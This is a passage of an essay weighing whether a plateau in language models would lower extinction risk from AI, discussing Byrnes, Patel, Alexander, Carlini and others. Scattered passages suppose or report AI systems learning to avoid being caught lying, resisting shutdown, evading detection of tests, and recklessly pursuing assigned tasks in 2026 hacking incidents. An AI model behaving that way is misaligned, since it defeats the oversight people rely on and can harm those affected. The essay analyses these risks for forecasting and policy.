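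There is a stronger case for writing down the separate probabilities than for publishing the total. Someone who gives superintelligence a 50% chance, and extinction a 20% chance if it arrives, can't consistently put the total risk at 1%. Events can also test some of the separate estimates. Time horizons and benchmark results show within months whether a forecast of capability was too low. Tests for deception and resistance to shutdown provide some evidence about harm, but only from systems that people can still switch off.

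## What would follow for the risk if language models stopped improving

Critics often answer warnings about extinction by arguing that language models can't become superintelligent, as Newport did in September. That argument implies a low risk of extinction only if we also assume that no other kind of AI will become superintelligent and that only the next few years matter.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects, like the critics, that language models will fall short of AI that would radically change the world. But in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he rejects their conclusion that this makes AI safe. One of his examples is Sarah Constantin's essay *Why I am not an AI doomer*, which he thought should have had a different title. Constantin agreed that human-level AI is possible, that by default it would kill everyone, and that making it value human life may be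 impossible. She doubted only that it would come soon and from larger language models.

In June 2026 Byrnes added that he regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that each new version of Stockfish easily beats the last, but chess programs won't take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things and always be bad at others that matter more. Some dangers would remain under that kind of limit, because a model that can't run a company could still become good enough at biology or hacking to help someone cause a disaster.

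Even if progress stopped completely, today's models would remain in use and institutions could keep handing them decisions, though how far they would go is uncertain. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, guessed that if progress stopped in June 2025, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment, because models couldn't learn on the job. Models have improved a good deal since then.

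### Ten years or a century

A plateau in language models would lower the risk of extinction much more for the next decade than for the century. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 90% chance by 2100, and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it arrives. The risk is then 5% for the decade and 9% for the century. If language models plateaued, the chances of arrival might fall to 15% and 80%. The risk for the decade would drop to 1.5%, but the risk for the century would still be 8%. For the century's risk to fall to 1%, the chance of any kind of AI becoming dangerous by 2100 would have to fall to 10%.

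The result depends on how long a successor to language models would take. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander estimates this with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If *a* years have passed since the last comparable advance, a simple version of the rule gives this chance of another within *t* years:

*t* / (*a* + *t*)

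The transformer is nine years old, so the formula gives a 25% chance that an equally large advance will arrive within three years and a 50% chance that one will arrive within nine. Modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, is 16 years old, so an advance on that scale has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years. By 2100, the chances are 89% for an advance as large as the transformer and 82% for one as large as deep learning.

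The only information about AI that the rule uses is two dates, and the next great advance might not be enough to produce human-level AI. Byrnes doesn't claim to know either, but in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he guessed 5 to 25 years for a new approach that leads to superintelligence. He added that even 25 years would call for urgent planning now, since people plan that far ahead for climate change and retirement.

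### Soon or much later

Many people expect a plateau to mean a long delay because progress so far has depended on rapid growth in computing power, which can't last. An early version of this argument appears in the essay *Will scaling work?* (Patel, December 2023), a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce artificial general intelligence by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right, in which case it would take much longer.

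Most of the Skeptic's predictions have failed. He expected high-quality text to run out in 2024, but developers were still training larger models in 2026. He cited an extrapolation in which an AI would need 10³⁵ operations of training to write a scientific paper, but by 2026 models were solving open problems in mathematics with far less. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, even the 400,000 to 500,000 new chips planned for OpenAI's Texas site would allow a training run of only about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. That is 25 million times less than the extrapolation required. The Skeptic also cited GPT-4's score of just 1.7% on SWE-bench, a test of real programming work. By August 2025 the best models solved about 75% of a checked selection of its problems.

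The Believer predicted that once a model got hard problems right one time in a hundred, developers could reward those successes and raise the rate to ninety in a hundred. Nine months later, OpenAI announced o1, which learned in roughly this way. But the Skeptic complained that a model needs many examples of an idea in training, whereas a child who learns that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, and this complaint has held up. By 2025 this lack of lasting learning had become Patel's own main doubt, and he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

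His forecasts have moved in both directions. After giving 70% in 2023, he gave 60% for the same date in an interview, according to Bankless' *Dwarkesh Patel*. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

In the June 2025 essay, Patel wrote that general intelligence would come "this decade or bust", though by "bust" he meant only a lower chance each year after that. Training compute had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he thought limits on chips, power and money would end that growth by about 2030. Progress would then depend mainly on better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports part of this, finding that rapid growth in compute, data and algorithms is technically feasible until around 2030 and that experts disagree about what happens afterwards.

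Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how long the delays might be. In their model, a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Slower growth in chips therefore holds back progress twice. The model implies that:

growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of research compute

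Here *c* is a constant estimated from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Under OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, models that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Models that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. That delay is longer because the 80% standard takes longer to reach, so more of the wait falls in the period of slow growth.

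The first of those dates may already be outdated. A month of work is about 167 hours, and the longest measured horizon was about 14 hours in February 2026. Reaching a month from there takes less than four doublings, which would be finished by early 2028 even at METR's slowest rate, before the slowdown in OpenAI's forecast. The delays would then apply mostly to longer tasks and higher reliability. The model's creators acknowledge that it also leaves out AI that speeds up research without extra chips, a possibility raised by METR's findings at Anthropic.

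The slowdown is likely to be gradual. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that bigger projects take longer to build and that investors prefer to see the returns from one step before paying for the next. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025. If it has 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, as Epoch AI infers from the company's forecasts, its capacity will still be growing 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold.

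Effective compute has been growing about fifteenfold a year. If that fell to threefold, the progress now made in one year would take about two and a half. Dangerous AI would therefore arrive "much later" only if it was still a long way off when the slowdown started and building it took ever more compute. Alexander expects a new approach to start with all the chips that companies bought for language models. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they wouldn't have to do again.

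### Would the successor be more dangerous?

Byrnes thinks a plateau in language models would be bad in one respect, because he expects whatever replaces them to be harder to align. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that an AI can do impressive things only by imitating people or by searching for whatever actions bring about a chosen result. He thinks language models get nearly all their ability from imitation, and that they mostly aren't ruthless because most people aren't.

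A system that searches for results has no such protection. If its developers penalise lying, it may learn only to avoid getting caught. Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from "brain-like" AI, which would use learning methods similar to the human brain's. In *Foom & Doom 2* he says that, in terms of safety, such AI is more like MuZero than like a language model. MuZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned board games and video games by planning ahead. LeCun's proposed systems would also plan towards goals, and Byrnes considers their alignment unsolved too.

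Byrnes also expects very little warning. He takes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as proof that a fairly simple and very powerful learning method exists, though nobody knows how the cortex learns. He guesses that once researchers find this method, they could train a human-level system on something like a single gaming graphics card. Turning a system that seems irrelevant into a superintelligence might take up to two years and no more than 30 person-years of research. Tens of thousands of groups could then build one, so governments would gain little from monitoring large data centres.

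A commenter on that essay replied, reasonably, that people will probably first build weak, inefficient versions of such a system on large clusters and combine them with language models and imitation. The commenter expected a system that could automate much of AI research to appear more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A simple idea can also take a long time to develop. You could explain the core of a language model in 30 pages, but getting from there to today's models took years of work. The cortex shows that a better learning method exists, but not that people will find it soon or that it will run on cheap hardware.

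The claim about ruthlessness is harder to assess. A commenter on the 2026 essay objected that people also pursue results, but have social instincts that restrain them, and that a language model trained further with reinforcement learning might keep the human-like aims it started with. In reply, Byrnes imagined millions of language models sealed in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asked whether they would invent new sciences, as people did. He thinks they could do so only by repeatedly keeping the ideas that produced results, and that this would gradually erase whatever they had learned from human text.

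Nobody has run anything like that experiment, so the dispute depends on how much human influence remains after long training that rewards results. Byrnes says that language models seemed nicer before developers began relying heavily on reinforcement learning, which is weak evidence for his side. On the other side, companies can't easily sell a system that ignores what customers want, so they have a reason to make new designs controllable, or at least make them look controllable.

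### Whether a plateau would buy useful time

On the more hopeful view, a plateau would give safety researchers time to catch up. They could study the same models for years instead of months, and governments could write rules for systems that weren't about to change. Some of this work would carry over to a different kind of AI. Researchers could reuse many of their tests for deception, and trustworthy language models could help monitor the new systems.

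Byrnes agrees that later is better, but doubts that most current work prepares for what he expects. *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* describes methods that many specialists in language models regard as progress, such as written constitutions for a model's behaviour and checks on whether a model detects that it is being tested. These methods could miss the main problem in a system that never learned its behaviour from people. Byrnes also thinks that by the time the new systems could help much with safety research, inventing superintelligence would be easier for them than aligning it.

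The extra time could also be short. Alexander expects companies to react to a plateau with a few months of confusion, then try new approaches until one works. Patel expects a sudden jump in the value of AI once models can learn on the job, because copies doing different jobs could pool everything they learn. But he expects clumsy early versions first, which would give people some warning. A plateau could reduce funding for safety research, since AI companies employ many of the people who do it. A few extra years would therefore help most if researchers used them to study goal-seeking systems in general, and if somebody other than the AI companies paid for the work.

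### If the models keep improving

Continued improvement would shorten the time available for safety work. If models can do a year's work by the end of 2029, as METR's trends imply, a safety project that needs ten years will finish too late. Developers would have to rely on methods that already exist, on whatever AI can help them discover, or on an agreement to slow down.

If the capability claim were true, that would not by itself show that the harm claim is true. It would rule out a technical plateau, which is one way humanity could survive, but alignment and oversight could still work. Byrnes says he would be slightly less worried if he believed that scaled-up language models were enough to transform the world, because he thinks they are the safer design. For him, evidence for the capability claim could count a little against the harm claim.

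The risk therefore depends on how the models improve as well as how fast. If the gains come mainly from learning more of what people know and how they behave, Byrnes's reason for fearing a successor applies less to language models. If they come from more and more training that rewards results, he expects language models to become ruthless too, and a plateau would then affect when the danger arrives more than how great it is. The hacking incidents of 2026, in which models pursued their assigned tasks recklessly, fit the second possibility better.

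### Deciding without knowing

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) argued in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that people should hold wide margins of error about how capable language models will become. He wrote it in March 2025, a week before he joined Anthropic. He wouldn't have been surprised if, within three to five years, the models did most economically useful mental work better than human experts, or if after five years they had only become cheaper and somewhat better.

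Carlini argues against confidently predicting a plateau because nobody has found a law that would cause one. Physics explains why a hot air balloon can't reach the moon, but the supposed limits on language models were assumptions, and models kept exceeding them. Around 2021 he was sure that predicting the next token could never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. He also argues against confidence in continued growth, because extrapolating from the American space programme in the 1960s would have led people to expect a base on the moon. The programme's share of the federal budget rose tenfold in three years and another fourfold in the next four, then halved within five years and never recovered.

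Carlini said he would expect a plateau to bring more disappointing models like GPT-4.5 and perhaps a loss of funding within a year or two. He would expect continued growth to bring models that help train the next generation. So far the evidence favours growth, since investment has kept rising and Claude now leads a substantial part of Anthropic's research. This evidence is a good reason to narrow the margins of error in forecasts for the next year or two, but a weaker reason to narrow them for the 2030s, because limits on compute have yet to take effect.

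In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) defends a more sceptical position that leads to similar decisions. He doubts three predictions: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. One of his reasons is that claims this extraordinary need extraordinary evidence. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that progress in the same direction will be slower, more uneven and less dramatic. He also thinks none of these arguments is conclusive, so collective decisions should allow for the possibility that the predictions are right.

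This is a sensible answer to anyone who treats a slow timetable as a refutation. However, someone can agree with Williams that we are heading towards more capable AI and a transformed society and still expect people to survive.

People who wrongly expect a plateau may have no time left to prepare, and nobody can undo an extinction. Expecting progress that never comes may instead waste money, lead to bad laws and lose the public's trust. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* predicts that investment in AI will collapse and urges effective altruists, many of whom fund or work on AI safety, to treat the collapse as a strong sign that they were too optimistic about AI's capabilities. A collapse should lead them to lower their near-term forecasts, but investors can lose money on a technology that later changes the world, as they did with the internet around 2000.

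Even a small chance of continued improvement can justify a good deal of preparation. Suppose a programme would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point if language models kept improving, and do nothing if they plateaued. Someone who gives continued improvement only a 20% chance should expect it to lower the risk by 0.2 points, twice the reduction in Gowers's calculation. As in his case, somebody has to show that the programme would work. Some measures could do harm if the forecast behind them is wrong.

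Byrnes thinks a pause on very large training runs would probably help if dangerous AI will be a scaled-up language model. If it will come from a different design, he thinks a pause would probably backfire by pushing researchers towards the new algorithms that design needs. Controls on chips have a similar weakness, since they do little against a system that needs few chips.

The measures below are useful whether or not language models plateau.

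| Measure | If language models keep improving | If they plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Better computer security and disease surveillance | Limits the damage from stronger models and the people who misuse them | Limits misuse of existing models and attacks by a later design |
| Research on aligning and safely testing goal-seeking systems | Applies to models that learn more and more from results | Prepares for a successor before anyone builds it |
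| Independent tests and compulsory reports of accidents | Show which dangerous abilities are growing | Show whether the plateau is real and may catch early versions of a successor |
| Legal permission for AI companies to cooperate on safety | Lets rivals slow down together | Lets them share what they learn about new designs |
| Keeping people able to take back important decisions | Slows a loss of control to stronger systems | Prevents dependence on unreliable ones |
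| Stricter rules that take effect at agreed test results | Come into force without a new political fight | Cost little, because models may never reach the threshold |

Byrnes supports legal permission for cooperation, which he thinks would help modestly. Carlini asked people who believe in a fundamental limit to write down in advance a result that would change their minds, and the last measure applies that advice to governments. Tests and thresholds work only if a dangerous system passes through weaker, measurable stages. If Byrnes is right that a successor could arrive almost without warning, tests and thresholds would come too late, and the research on goal-seeking systems would have to be finished before there was anything to test.
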